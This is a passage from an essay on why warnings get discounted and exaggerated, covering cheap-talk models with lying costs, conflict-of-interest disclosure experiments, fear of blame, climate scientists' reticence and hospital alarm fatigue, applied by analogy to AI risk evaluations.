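An unbiased newcomer would therefore be tempted to exaggerate. To get an average response of 10, she would have to publish 25, which the credulous readers would believe and the suspicious ones would cut to 5. This exaggeration is purely strategic, because her only aim is to cancel the discount.

If all senders were like her, the habit would die out. With b at zero and readers who start by subtracting 20, the same rule gives inflation of 15, then 11.25, then 8.4, and so on towards zero, because readers see each time that she inflated less than they assumed and then subtract less. Unfounded suspicion fades in this way as long as some readers are credulous and the others learn how much she inflated. With AI warnings, they may never learn this. If no readers are credulous, she can go on adding 20 and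 they can go on subtracting 20 indefinitely, even with full information and without anybody being deceived.

### When overstating has a price

Senders may have other reasons not to misstate what they know. An auditor may catch them, they may have to spend time doctoring the figures, or they may simply dislike lying. Kartik and colleagues represent these reasons by adding a penalty of k × (m − x)² to the sender's loss, where k is the lying cost. The penalty is almost zero for a small misstatement and quadruples when the misstatement doubles. The model now treats all readers as strategic.

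The sender keeps raising her number until one more point isn't worth it. If readers believe her to have found one point more danger, she gains about 2b. Publishing one more point adds about 2k × (m − x) to her penalty. The two are equal when

m − x = b/k

This is the inflation that she approaches as the true danger rises. At the very bottom of the scale there is none, because a sender who found no danger has nobody below her to be confused with. For the evaluator with a bias of 5, their equations give these results:

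| Lying cost k | Inflation approaches | Report for a private rating of 10 | Penalty at high ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 24.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 14.7 | 25 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

In every row, readers work back to the true 10. The evaluator incurs a penalty for exaggerating and misleads no one. But she can't stop on her own, because readers expect a report of 14.7 from someone who found 10 and would take a report of 10 to mean that she had found less.

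The last column (k times the square of b/k) suggests that she might welcome a stricter penalty. Quadrupling k cuts both her inflation and her total penalty to a quarter. Anything that makes a misstatement easier to catch, such as publishing the test records, could therefore help both honest and biased evaluators. The model has some experimental support, as de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) found that lying costs explained their subjects' behaviour better than the alternatives.

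### Crowding at the top of the scale

The results with full decoding need a scale with no maximum, which might suit a share price but doesn't suit a rating out of 100 or a list of risk levels. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies the same penalty on a scale with a maximum. Each sender has to claim more than she found to stand out from those who found less, until the claims reach the top of the scale. Lower results can still be told apart, but senders with the highest results all report the maximum.

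Kartik's equations put the break at about 80 for the evaluator with a bias of 5 and a lying cost of 0.25. She reports a 60 as about 79 and a 79 as about 99, and readers can work out the true result from either report. She reports every result above 80 as 100. Readers who see a 100 know only that the truth is between 80 and 100, so they respond with 90. If the lying cost were 1, she would report only results above 93 as 100.

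As the lying cost falls towards zero, senders across nearly the whole scale claim the maximum. Kartik shows that when the cost is very small, there is generally an equilibrium in which every sender literally claims the maximum. Senders may still convey some information by choosing among phrases that all mean "maximum". With a bias of 5, three such phrases could serve the same purpose as "low", "middle" and "high" in Crawford and Sobel's model, so an evaluator who found almost nothing would use the mildest synonym for "catastrophic".

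If something like this happened to AI warnings, the top label would stop distinguishing cases just when readers most needed it to. But many models can receive the top label without anyone exaggerating, because honest evaluators will also put more models in the highest category if models become more capable. In that case, the remedy is to add higher categories to the scale.

Lying costs also help communication. Without them, no information gets through when the bias is 25 points or more. With a lying cost of 0.25, Kartik's results imply that some information gets through for any bias below 50 points. A higher lying cost raises that limit.

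Kartik also considers vague reports, which matter for phrases like "we cannot rule out". He lets a strongly biased sender stay silent or give a range instead of a number, without penalty if the range contains the truth. In the equilibrium he describes, readers respond to a range as if the truth were at the bottom of it, because a sender who wanted more alarm would have named a higher minimum if she honestly could. On this reasoning, "we cannot rule out serious help" from an evaluator known to favour alarm should worry readers very little, since the phrase is compatible with no help at all. That would be a harsh reading of an evaluator whose tests failed to settle the question, but the model doesn't include such evaluators, because every sender in it knows the truth exactly.

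### Labels and numbers together

Most AI evaluations give readers both test scores and a verdict, such as whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Bertomeu (2026) studies reports of this kind in *Private Languages*. One of his examples is an analyst who publishes a price target along with a recommendation to buy, hold or sell. The recommendation is cheap talk, but the analyst would find it awkward to distort the price target, because that would mean departing from what their valuation model produces. Bertomeu calls this reference point an anchor. Readers don't see it, and it can be wrong.

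In his model, readers take a price target as better news when it comes with a "buy" rating than when the same target comes with a "hold" rating. By analogy, a virology score of 0.58 should worry readers more if the evaluator has also written that the AI model crosses a threshold than if she has written that it doesn't.

Whether to use both depends on the sender's bias:

- When the bias is very small, labels alone are best for both sides. The sender can already use many narrow labels, and adding numbers forces her to make them slightly wider, which loses more information than the numbers supply.
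- At a moderate bias, a label and a number together can beat either alone. Bertomeu demonstrates this with a numerical example in which both sender and readers gain.
- When the bias is large, the labels are worthless and only the number carries information.

Surprisingly, readers learn more when the penalty for departing from the anchor is small. A sender who sticks rigidly to a faulty internal score passes its errors on to her readers. When the penalty is small, she inflates a great deal, and she inflates more when the danger is greater, so differences in the true danger affect her report much more than errors in the score do.

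In the version of the model with bell-shaped distributions, suppose the error in the anchor is typically half as large as the variation in the truth. By Bertomeu's formulas, lowering the reporting cost from 2 to 0.1 then reduces readers' remaining uncertainty, measured as variance, from 11 per cent of its original level to 0.2 per cent. Average inflation rises from 0.4 times the sender's bias to 9.8 times. This result requires a scale with room for such inflated numbers, which a rating out of 100 or a percentage of tasks completed doesn't have.

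The analogy with AI is also imperfect because Bertomeu assumes that the sender chooses the label before she sees the anchor, or that some rule stops her from using the anchor to choose it. AI developers normally look at the scores first. He proves that simple ordered labels can't be sustained in his model if the sender picks them after seeing the anchor. His results are a good reason to publish scores next to verdicts when readers suspect a moderate bias, but they don't establish how well this works when developers choose the verdict after seeing the scores.

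### Where the assumptions matter

All these calculations assume that readers know how biased the sender is and can subtract the bias. Suppose instead that half of all evaluators tell the truth, the other half add 20 points, and readers can't tell which is which. A reader who sees a 30 doesn't know whether the private rating was 30 or 10, and if both are equally likely, she should estimate 20. Her estimate is then 10 points too low if the evaluator was honest and 10 points too high if the evaluator exaggerated. Readers can therefore be right on average, and make no mistake they could correct, while still discounting honest warnings too heavily.

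Senders would adapt to readers' uncertainty about their bias. In work by Morgan and Stocken that Jiang summarises, investors don't know whether a stock analyst is unbiased or wants them to buy. Good news about a stock isn't credible, but bad news is, because a biased analyst would have no reason to invent it. If readers suspect an evaluator of favouring alarm, they would believe her when she reports that a model is safe. She could reassure them precisely but warn them only in broad categories, even if she were unbiased.

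Chung and Harbaugh conclude from their experiments that disclosing the sender's incentives can improve communication but does not necessarily make the advice unbiased.

The direction of the bias matters as much as its size. A developer that wants to avoid costly safeguards would like a weaker response than the facts justify, which reverses the pattern. In the example in Dean's slides, a downward bias of 1/20 moves the cut-offs to 0.533, 0.867 and 1, so the vaguest message covers the lowest risks and the most precise one covers the highest. With credulous readers, the sender would understate, and its reports would crowd together at the bottom of the scale. Sceptical readers should add to such a developer's figures instead of subtracting from them. Since developers have reasons to lean both ways, a reader who automatically discounts their warnings may be correcting in the wrong direction.

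A second sender can make more precise reports possible. In theory, readers could get the whole truth from two biased experts by threatening to do something both would hate whenever their reports disagreed. Wolitzky explains that this threat is fragile, because the reports might disagree through an honest mistake. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) requires equilibria to survive a broad range of beliefs about such mistakes, and under that requirement the experts can again convey only ranges. Lu found that readers do best to consult experts whose biases are small and opposite. On that view, an evaluator who leans towards alarm and a developer who leans towards reassurance could be more useful together than two evaluators who lean the same way.

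Having several audiences can similarly help keep a sender honest. Suppose a company wants customers to overestimate its model's capabilities and regulators to underestimate them. In private, it would tell them different things. If it has to make one public statement to both, the two incentives may cancel out, and Wolitzky notes that truthful communication can then become possible. But if the sender's interests conflict sharply with those of one audience, another audience that could have trusted it in private may be unable to trust its public statement.

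Finally, most of these models end after one message, so they leave out reputation. In the spiral, the evaluator reports many times but never worries about the next report. A sender who did worry might stay honest, or might build trust only to exploit it later. Kartik and colleagues describe an early model by Sobel in which a sender with opposed interests tells the truth at first to build credibility, then exploits that credibility near the end. A record of accurate reports is therefore weaker evidence of honesty when the sender has so far had little to gain by lying.

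Senders hold back in some experiments. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) gave leaders private information about a joint investment that was often better for the leader than for the followers. The leaders passed up chances to recommend investing, even when investing might have paid them, to remain credible.

In a model by Olszewski that Kartik and colleagues also describe, honesty is the only equilibrium when the sender cares enough about seeming honest and readers get some independent indication of what she knew. Readers of AI evaluations rarely get such an indication unless an outside group tests the same AI model.

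## What advisers and experts do when they expect to be doubted

In the formal models, a biased sender inflates her figures further as more of her readers become suspicious. Experiments with paid advisers partly support this. But people who think about warning of a disaster often worry more about looking alarmist, and climate scientists may have understated some of the dangers they study.

### The coin-jar experiment

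The best-known experiment concerns conflicts of interest, in which an adviser can gain by giving bad advice. The usual remedy is to disclose the conflict to the client. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make the advice worse. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the full procedure and results.

The experimenters assigned each of 147 Carnegie Mellon University students the role of adviser or estimator. An adviser examined a jar of coins closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value. The six jars were worth $18.16 on average. The players were anonymous, and the experimenter shuffled the advice in every round, so nobody could count on having the same partner twice.

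Estimators earned up to $5 for accurately guessing the value of a jar. Some advisers earned money on the same scale, and their estimators knew it. The other advisers earned more the further the estimator's guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. Some of their estimators knew nothing about this conflict. The rest read, in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion, that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator guessed.

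Every adviser also recorded a private best estimate and could earn up to $2 more if it was accurate. The experimenters could therefore measure exaggeration directly, as the gap between an adviser's claim and her private estimate.

| Average per jar | Aligned pay | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
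| Advice above private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Distance between guess and advice | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

(The rows don't subtract exactly, partly because some answers were missing.)

Disclosing the advisers' conflict of interest more than doubled their exaggeration. It raised the advice by $4.00, but estimators increased their discount, the gap between the advice and their guess, by less than $2.50. About 70 per cent of the advisers whose conflict was disclosed exaggerated more than the average adviser whose conflict was not. Estimators learned the true values in the last three rounds, but this didn't noticeably help them.

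The increases in advice, exaggeration and error were statistically significant. Several other differences between the hidden and disclosed conditions were not significant at the usual 0.05 level: the higher guesses (p = 0.19), the larger discount (p = 0.11), the estimators' lower earnings (p = 0.052) and the advisers' higher earnings (p = 0.07). The experiment is therefore good evidence that disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more and made estimators less accurate, but weaker evidence about how much disclosure changed the discounting.

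Whether estimators discounted "too little" also depends on the benchmark. After disclosure their average guess was $18.14, almost exactly the true average of $18.16. The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice moved the average guess towards the truth, even though individual guesses were further off. Cain therefore also measured errors against what advisers with aligned pay privately thought the jars were worth. On that measure the average error was $3.41 with aligned pay, $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

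The hypothesis about AI warnings is that audiences end up with lower estimates than the sender's own. Comparing the average guess with the average private estimate gives a rough test. On average, estimators guessed $1.19 above their advisers' private estimates when they knew of the conflict of interest, and 2 cents above when they didn't. Only estimators whose advisers had aligned pay guessed below their advisers' estimates, by $1.41. They had no reason to suspect those advisers, so they probably thought, after a brief look, that the jar held less. An audience can therefore underrate what an honest sender tells it without distrusting her.

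One reason people discount too little is anchoring, the tendency for a judgement to stay close to a number the person has just seen. In an experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the US population, then 281 million. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some also read a warning that whoever supplied it wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

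### Strategy or moral licence

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may exaggerate strategically, to offset the discount they expect from a warned client, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, which is called moral licence. The coin-jar experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that advisers will advise higher figures after disclosure, and the private estimates show only how far each adviser exaggerated.

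In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) concede that strategic exaggeration may not make much sense. An adviser who cared only about money should already have exaggerated as much as possible before any disclosure. But an adviser may worry that the client will ignore an absurd number, in which case the best amount of exaggeration depends on the discount the adviser expects. The coin-jar advisers also earned nothing extra once the client's guess was more than $5 too high. If they expected a larger discount, they would have had to suggest a higher number to bring the guess to that point.

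*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested the two mechanisms, strategic exaggeration and moral licence, separately. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, as the strategic explanation predicts. A smaller group made it less biased because they expected clients who knew of the conflict to ignore anything too obviously exaggerated, which Loewenstein and colleagues call "strategic restraint". In the other test, participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone if a disclosure came first. This is evidence that people think this way, but it doesn't establish how much of the extra exaggeration in the coin-jar experiment came from moral licence.

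General research on moral licence suggests that its influence may be modest. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and Chinn, 2025), a meta-analysis, pooled studies of whether people behave less morally after behaving well. It found a small overall effect (0.18 standard deviations) and strong support for it only when somebody was watching. Disclosure differs from the general case, though, because it gives the adviser an excuse as well as a good deed to her credit.

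The two motives would need different remedies. An evaluator who exaggerates strategically has less reason to do so once she learns that readers believe her. One who feels licensed to exaggerate because she disclosed her interest could continue even then.

### House prices and a grid of dots

In the coin-jar experiment, estimators had little information of their own and changed partners. Cain's second experiment, published in the 2011 paper, dealt with both problems. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for between $175,000 and $200,384. Advisers also knew the tax authorities' valuations and what comparable houses had sold for. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and both learned the sale prices of the second and third houses before moving on to the next. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict copied out the disclosure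 by hand.

Advisers with a hidden conflict of interest suggested prices about $31,000 above their own estimates. Disclosure increased the gap to about $52,000. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, by about $26,000 compared with $11,000. But the advice had risen by about $19,000 and the discount by only $14,000, so the average guess rose from $221,209 to $229,605, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Estimators' earnings fell significantly, from $1.37 to $0.87 per house.

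Advisers with aligned pay suggested prices within $4,000 of their own estimates on average, and estimators took less than $1,000 off those suggestions. These advisers had nothing to gain by exaggerating and little doubt to compensate for. Neither experiment therefore tested the case that matters most to the hypothesis about AI, an honest sender whose audience expects her to exaggerate.

FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one direct replication, by Sunita Sah in 2019, and classes it as successful. Advisers again exaggerated more after disclosure. But Sah found little or no sign that the people they advised guessed higher, became less accurate or discounted the advice more. When she pooled her results with the original ones, those people were still worse off financially after disclosure. The effect on advisers is therefore better established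 than the effect on the people they advise.

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found a similar pattern with a different task. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew that exactly 409 were filled in. Their clients saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if they guessed the number of filled dots to within ten. Advisers earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was too high by at least 100. On average, advisers overstated the number by 29 when the conflict of interest was hidden and by 92 when it was disclosed.

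Clients who knew of the conflict trusted the advice less, rating their trust at 2.98 out of 5, compared with 3.48 among clients who didn't know. Yet the informed clients' guesses were 100 dots too high on average, slightly further off than the advice itself, while the uninformed clients' guesses were only 14 too high. People who say they distrust a sender evidently don't always discount what she says, so surveys of trust in AI companies can't measure how much readers discount the companies' warnings.

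Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make people more likely to follow biased advice. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people chose between two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Among those whose adviser recommended the worse draw, 52 per cent took it when the adviser's conflict was hidden and 81 per cent when it was disclosed. People who knew of the conflict trusted the advice less, but they felt awkward about refusing it because that might seem to accuse the adviser of corruption. The effect weakened when they could choose in private. Most readers of a published AI evaluation decide in private, so they should feel less of this pressure.

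Experts may not adjust for conflicts of interest either. Maderer (2019) reported in *Study*, a Carnegie Mellon news release, that disclosing authors' conflicts did not affect journal reviewers' recommendations or their ratings of methods, conclusions and objectivity. The reviewers weren't necessarily wrong, since a paper can be sound even if its author has a conflict.

In another experiment from the 2011 paper, people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value but gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict. Loewenstein and colleagues found that the second opinion helped only when the conflicted advice was clearly biased, each adviser's position was disclosed and both opinions arrived together. These conditions will seldom all hold for readers of AI evaluations.

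### When disclosure makes advice more honest

In the coin-jar and house-price experiments, advisers couldn't avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein repeated the dot task but let advisers choose to be paid for accuracy instead. Sixty-three per cent chose the conflict when their choice would stay hidden, but only 33 per cent did when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high instead of 62, and 35 per cent of clients guessed correctly, compared with 14 per cent without it.

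The advisers who turned down the conflict of interest earned less than those who accepted it, and most gave ethical reasons for their choice. In another experiment with 248 advisers, 39 per cent accepted the conflict when nobody would know, 16 per cent when they had to disclose it and 23 per cent when disclosure was optional. When it was optional, clients were told if an adviser had chosen not to disclose, so keeping silent would have looked suspicious. Disclosure can therefore make advisers more honest if they can still turn down the conflict.

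Other experimenters found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could be caught. Koch and Schmidt gave clients feedback and let advisers build reputations, while Church and Kuang let investors impose sanctions for bad advice. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a very narrow range for the true value, so feedback often revealed when an adviser had lied by suggesting a value outside it. In Church and Kuang's experiment, once the investor chose to start sanctions, the system punished every adviser who had given bad advice, even if the investor hadn't noticed anything wrong.

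Cain helped run the original experiments and so has a stake in the argument, but the distinction is useful. The house-price advisers also had a continuing relationship and feedback, and they exaggerated anyway. A house is hard to value, so a client who later learned the sale price couldn't be sure whether the adviser had lied or made an honest mistake.

The dot experiment complicates the argument a little, because disclosure made advisers exaggerate more even though they knew the exact answer and couldn't tell themselves they had merely been optimistic. But they gave advice only once, to a stranger, and had no reputation to lose. The chance of being caught seems to restrain senders more than their own knowledge of the truth. In the formal models, a lying cost restrains them in much the same way.

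Professional norms may matter too. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could either raise or lower the bias in advice. Disclosure reminded advisers of the norms they associated with their setting, so its effect depended on whether they thought those norms put clients or themselves first. Cain and Banker object that some of the experiments didn't separate norms from deniability. The medical advisers had to recommend something clearly worse for the patient, while the financial advisers could plausibly claim to believe their advice. They argue that when Sah removed this difference, the results established only that medical norms reduce deliberate lying, which is a narrower claim than that they reduce bias.

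An AI evaluator may be more like the house-price advisers than like a doctor who knows which treatment is better. If a dangerous capability is hard to measure, the evaluator can give a high estimate without knowing that it is wrong.

### Keeping quiet for fear of blame

Someone who expects a hostile reception can also say nothing. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found in ten studies with 5,342 participants that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but very large risks because they feared being blamed if the harm didn't happen.

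In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5 per cent chance that a dangerous new virus would emerge within three years. A $10 billion vaccine programme would prevent all the harm but would be wasted if the virus never appeared. Participants leaned slightly towards warning society even if their names would be public, rating their likelihood of doing so at 4.56 on a scale from 1 to 7. The rating was 5.25 if they could stay anonymous.

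The researchers asked 539 people about a storm with either a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 per cent chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same, so the comparison separates the effect of a small probability from the effect of small stakes. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income for anonymity when the storm was unlikely. They expected more blame then, because the warning would probably turn out to be a false alarm.

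Five hundred AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences gave similar answers. They were asked to compare an unlikely but severe risk from AI with a likely but moderate one, and to treat both as equally important to prepare for. They worried more about being criticized for warning of the unlikely risk (3.56 compared with 2.96). This fits Grace's suspicion that fear of such criticism keeps people quiet.

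These situations were imagined, and the AI researchers rated how worried they were, not what they would do. A researcher who worries about criticism may still publish. In the virus study, unlike the coin-jar experiment, participants were assured that decision-makers would take their warnings seriously. They were therefore afraid of being blamed after being believed, so the study can't show how they would have reacted to disbelief.

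The fear seems justified, because in another study people thought a warning less justifiable when the danger failed to appear, and judges and lawyers made the same mistake. Participants were more willing to warn if they had objective evidence or if others had already spoken. The first person to warn of a speculative danger has neither, and is therefore in the worst position. Anonymity would help, but it would give readers less information for deciding whom to trust.

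### Climate scientists and "least drama"

For decades, critics have accused climate scientists of exaggerating. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that they tend to understate instead, a habit the paper calls "erring on the side of least drama". It compares earlier predictions with what happened, focusing on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

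In 2001 the IPCC predicted that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster in summer than the models had predicted. The IPCC's projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although the frozen ground holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

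Not every prediction was too low. The IPCC's first report overestimated warming, and its later temperature predictions were roughly right. Its judgements about hurricanes were slightly firmer than those of a later group of ten experts. Brysse and colleagues also cite a study by the climatologist James Risbey, who found words such as "catastrophic" and "irreversible" reasonable in discussions of climate change, given the science.

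Brysse and colleagues explain the pattern of understatement mainly by professional norms. Scientists value restraint, so they demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Brysse and colleagues also suggest that scientists may understate a danger because they fear being accused of alarmism. In that case, expecting doubt would make their warnings milder, which is the reverse of strategic exaggeration.

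Gavin (2019), a climate scientist, disputes this in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, a post on the blog RealClimate. He thinks the low forecasts reflect scientists' preference for what they can calculate, with too few warnings about what they left out. He also cites dramatic predictions by scientists, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice, and argues that critics attacked them because they lacked a physical basis, not because they were dramatic.

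A reader signing as "stefan" replied that such scientists are exceptions. Colleagues may ridicule anyone who takes an extreme position, and a report that needs many authors' agreement tends towards what the most cautious will accept. The published statement could then be milder than many of its authors' private views, even if none of them meant to understate anything.

As with false alarms, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the scientists misstated their beliefs. If they demanded more evidence before believing anything alarming, they sincerely reported biased beliefs. Brysse and colleagues' comparisons are better evidence that scientists don't generally exaggerate than that they deliberately hold back.

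Experts may also hold back to protect their credibility. *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy* (Oreskes and Lewandowsky, 2015) describes a dispute over this. The climate scientist James Hansen warned colleagues that their reluctance to speak out could delay action, while others feared that scientists would lose the public's trust if they raised false alarms. Both sides want people to take the danger seriously, but they disagree about whether strong language helps.

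### Being effective and being honest

In a statement that Brysse and colleagues quote in full, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that scientists must tell the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat, but as human beings they also want to reduce the risk of disaster. That takes public support, and therefore media coverage, so he said they have to offer "scary scenarios", simplify, and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve, and said each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest".

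Critics often quote the part of Schneider's statement about scary scenarios as proof that climate scientists exaggerate on purpose. They leave out the ending, where he said he hoped the right balance between being effective and being honest "means being both". He was also complaining that journalism gives nobody enough time to explain both the threat and the caveats. Still, a scientist who followed the part about scary scenarios and left out doubts she thought important would exaggerate the evidence, even if every scenario she described was possible.

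Schneider's scientist simplifies to get on the news at all, not to offset disbelief. The result could look exactly like strategic exaggeration, but she would keep simplifying even if readers became more trusting, because she would still be competing for attention.

Scientists who want to be effective may also understate a risk. Gavin discusses the idea that they might play down the worst cases to avoid discouraging people and to keep the public hopeful and willing to act. He calls this a reverse double ethical bind and sees little evidence that it drives many scientists. He also doubts that scientists can predict the effects of their wording well enough to make such tactics worthwhile. An evaluator who slants her findings to get the right reaction has the same problem, because she must predict how readers will respond as well as judge how dangerous the model is.

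### What predicts which response

The advisers who exaggerated earned more when their audience responded more strongly, and could expect little or no punishment. The participants in Caviola and colleagues' virus study gained nothing from a strong response and expected blame if the virus never appeared. Incentives therefore probably predict the direction of a misstatement better than the expectation of doubt alone does. In the coin-jar and house-price experiments, disclosure amplified an exaggeration that the pay scheme had already produced. No comparable evidence shows that doubt makes an unbiased sender exaggerate.

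Fear of blame probably suppresses warnings of unlikely catastrophes most, because such warnings nearly always turn out to be false alarms. It probably also deters a named individual who speaks first more than it deters one of many signatories.

The two pressures can operate in the same organisation. A company might gain from making its model sound powerful, while one of its researchers keeps quiet about a remote danger because colleagues would call her an alarmist. The company's public statements could then overstate some risks and omit others.

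The fictional evaluator, whose private rating is 10, would be most tempted to publish 25 if her funding grew with her readers' alarm and nobody could repeat her test. If no money depended on the response and she had to put her name to the first warning of an unlikely catastrophe, she might publish 5 or nothing.

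## Alarm fatigue in hospitals and with AI-generated alerts

Automated alarms go off far more often than there is danger, even though a heart monitor has nothing to gain from a response. The people who build monitors and choose their settings, however, risk more from a missed emergency than from a false alarm. If a monitor stays silent while a patient's heart stops, the family and the regulators will want to know who chose its settings, but nobody investigates a false alarm that takes up half a minute of a nurse's time.

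When a needless alarm takes half a minute of a nurse's time and a missed one could mean a death, the cost-loss rule justifies an alarm at a very low probability, so a designer who chooses a low threshold isn't exaggerating. But the rule treats each alarm separately. If every needless alarm makes nurses a little slower to answer the next one, it also puts other patients at risk, and the manufacturer doesn't bear that risk.

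Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note that very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often still give mostly false warnings. This happens when emergencies are rare. If ten of 100,000 one-minute periods contain an emergency, a monitor that catches all ten and misfires in only one in a thousand of the others will give about 100 false alarms.

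Staff who hear alarms all day may develop alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response after many that needed no action. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) describe a patient who died at a prestigious hospital after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. In 2014 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, made alarm safety a national goal, so hospitals now have some reason to worry about too many alarms as well as too few.

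### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the 461 patients who occupied a San Francisco hospital's 77 intensive-care beds in March 2013, a total of 2,558,760. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded signals and found that 88.8 per cent were false, meaning that the patient didn't have the rhythm the monitor had identified. Alarms for ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes without treatment, were false 32 per cent of the time, while those for an abnormally slow rhythm called ventricular bradycardia were false 97 per cent of the time. One patient set off 5,725 of the alarms and so heavily influenced the overall rate. But even if all of that patient's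 alarms were false, about 80 per cent of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Many of the correct alarms needed no action either. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of those episodes, all life-threatening, lasted 30 seconds or more, and guidelines don't recommend drug treatment for shorter ones.

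The hospital's own settings added to the noise. By default, the monitors displayed a silent message for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a disturbance that needs no treatment. The hospital had replaced the message with two beeps, which sounded 4,361 times in a month, and 95 per cent of these alarms were false. It had also made several other silent messages audible, though it had softened two of the loudest alarms. This fits the idea that hospitals worry more about missed events than about noise, but it's only one hospital, and its doctors may have had medical reasons for the changes.

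Some of the false alarms did not make patients any safer. The patient with 5,725 alarms had weak heart signals in six of the monitor's seven recordings, but the software could have used the seventh, which was adequate. Another patient set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody had adjusted the limits to suit a known, persistent condition. Better software and individual settings could prevent alarms like these without raising the threshold for everyone.

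Drew and colleagues counted alarms and checked their accuracy, but didn't measure how quickly staff responded. The study shows that nurses have plenty of reason to tire of alarms, but not that they actually do.

### Slower nurses and dismissed reminders

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) measured how quickly nurses responded to alarms. The researchers filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for a total of 210 hours and called an alarm actionable if it was correct and warranted treatment or a consultation. By that standard, 87 per cent of alarms in intensive care and 99 per cent on the ordinary ward were not actionable. The Hospitalist used the ward figure in its headline, *99% of Medical-Device Monitoring Alerts Not Actionable* (2015).

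They then measured how long nurses took to respond to alarms when no clinician was in the room. The more non-actionable alarms a patient had set off in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took. Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but a nurse whose patient has set off 80 alarms probably also has more to do. She has also learned that this patient's alarms don't require action.

Bonafide's group later filmed the care of 100 children and examined more of these possible causes. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reported that response times depended on how long a nurse had been working, how serious the condition was and how many patients she had. This time, the number of recent non-actionable alarms had no association with response time. Nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond, but only about one minute if the monitor signalled a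 potentially lethal rhythm, so they were evidently still hearing the alarms and could pick out the most important ones.

Doctors face a similar stream of warnings from electronic health records. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of alerts to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of New York clinics. The system issued 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies, and the clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of them. Because acceptance could hardly fall any lower, these prescribing alerts reveal little about what makes people stop responding.

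The system issued 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and a typical clinician accepted 19 per cent of those they received. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10 per cent less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share that repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients they saw made no difference.

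Dismissing an alert can be the right decision. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians dismissed 88 per cent of repeated reminders if they had dismissed the first one, compared with 52 per cent if they had accepted it. A doctor who has already decided that a patient doesn't need a test has no reason to reconsider just because the same reminder reappears. The researchers had no record of which dismissals were appropriate, so they couldn't tell how many patients, if any, were harmed.

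### Why people stop responding

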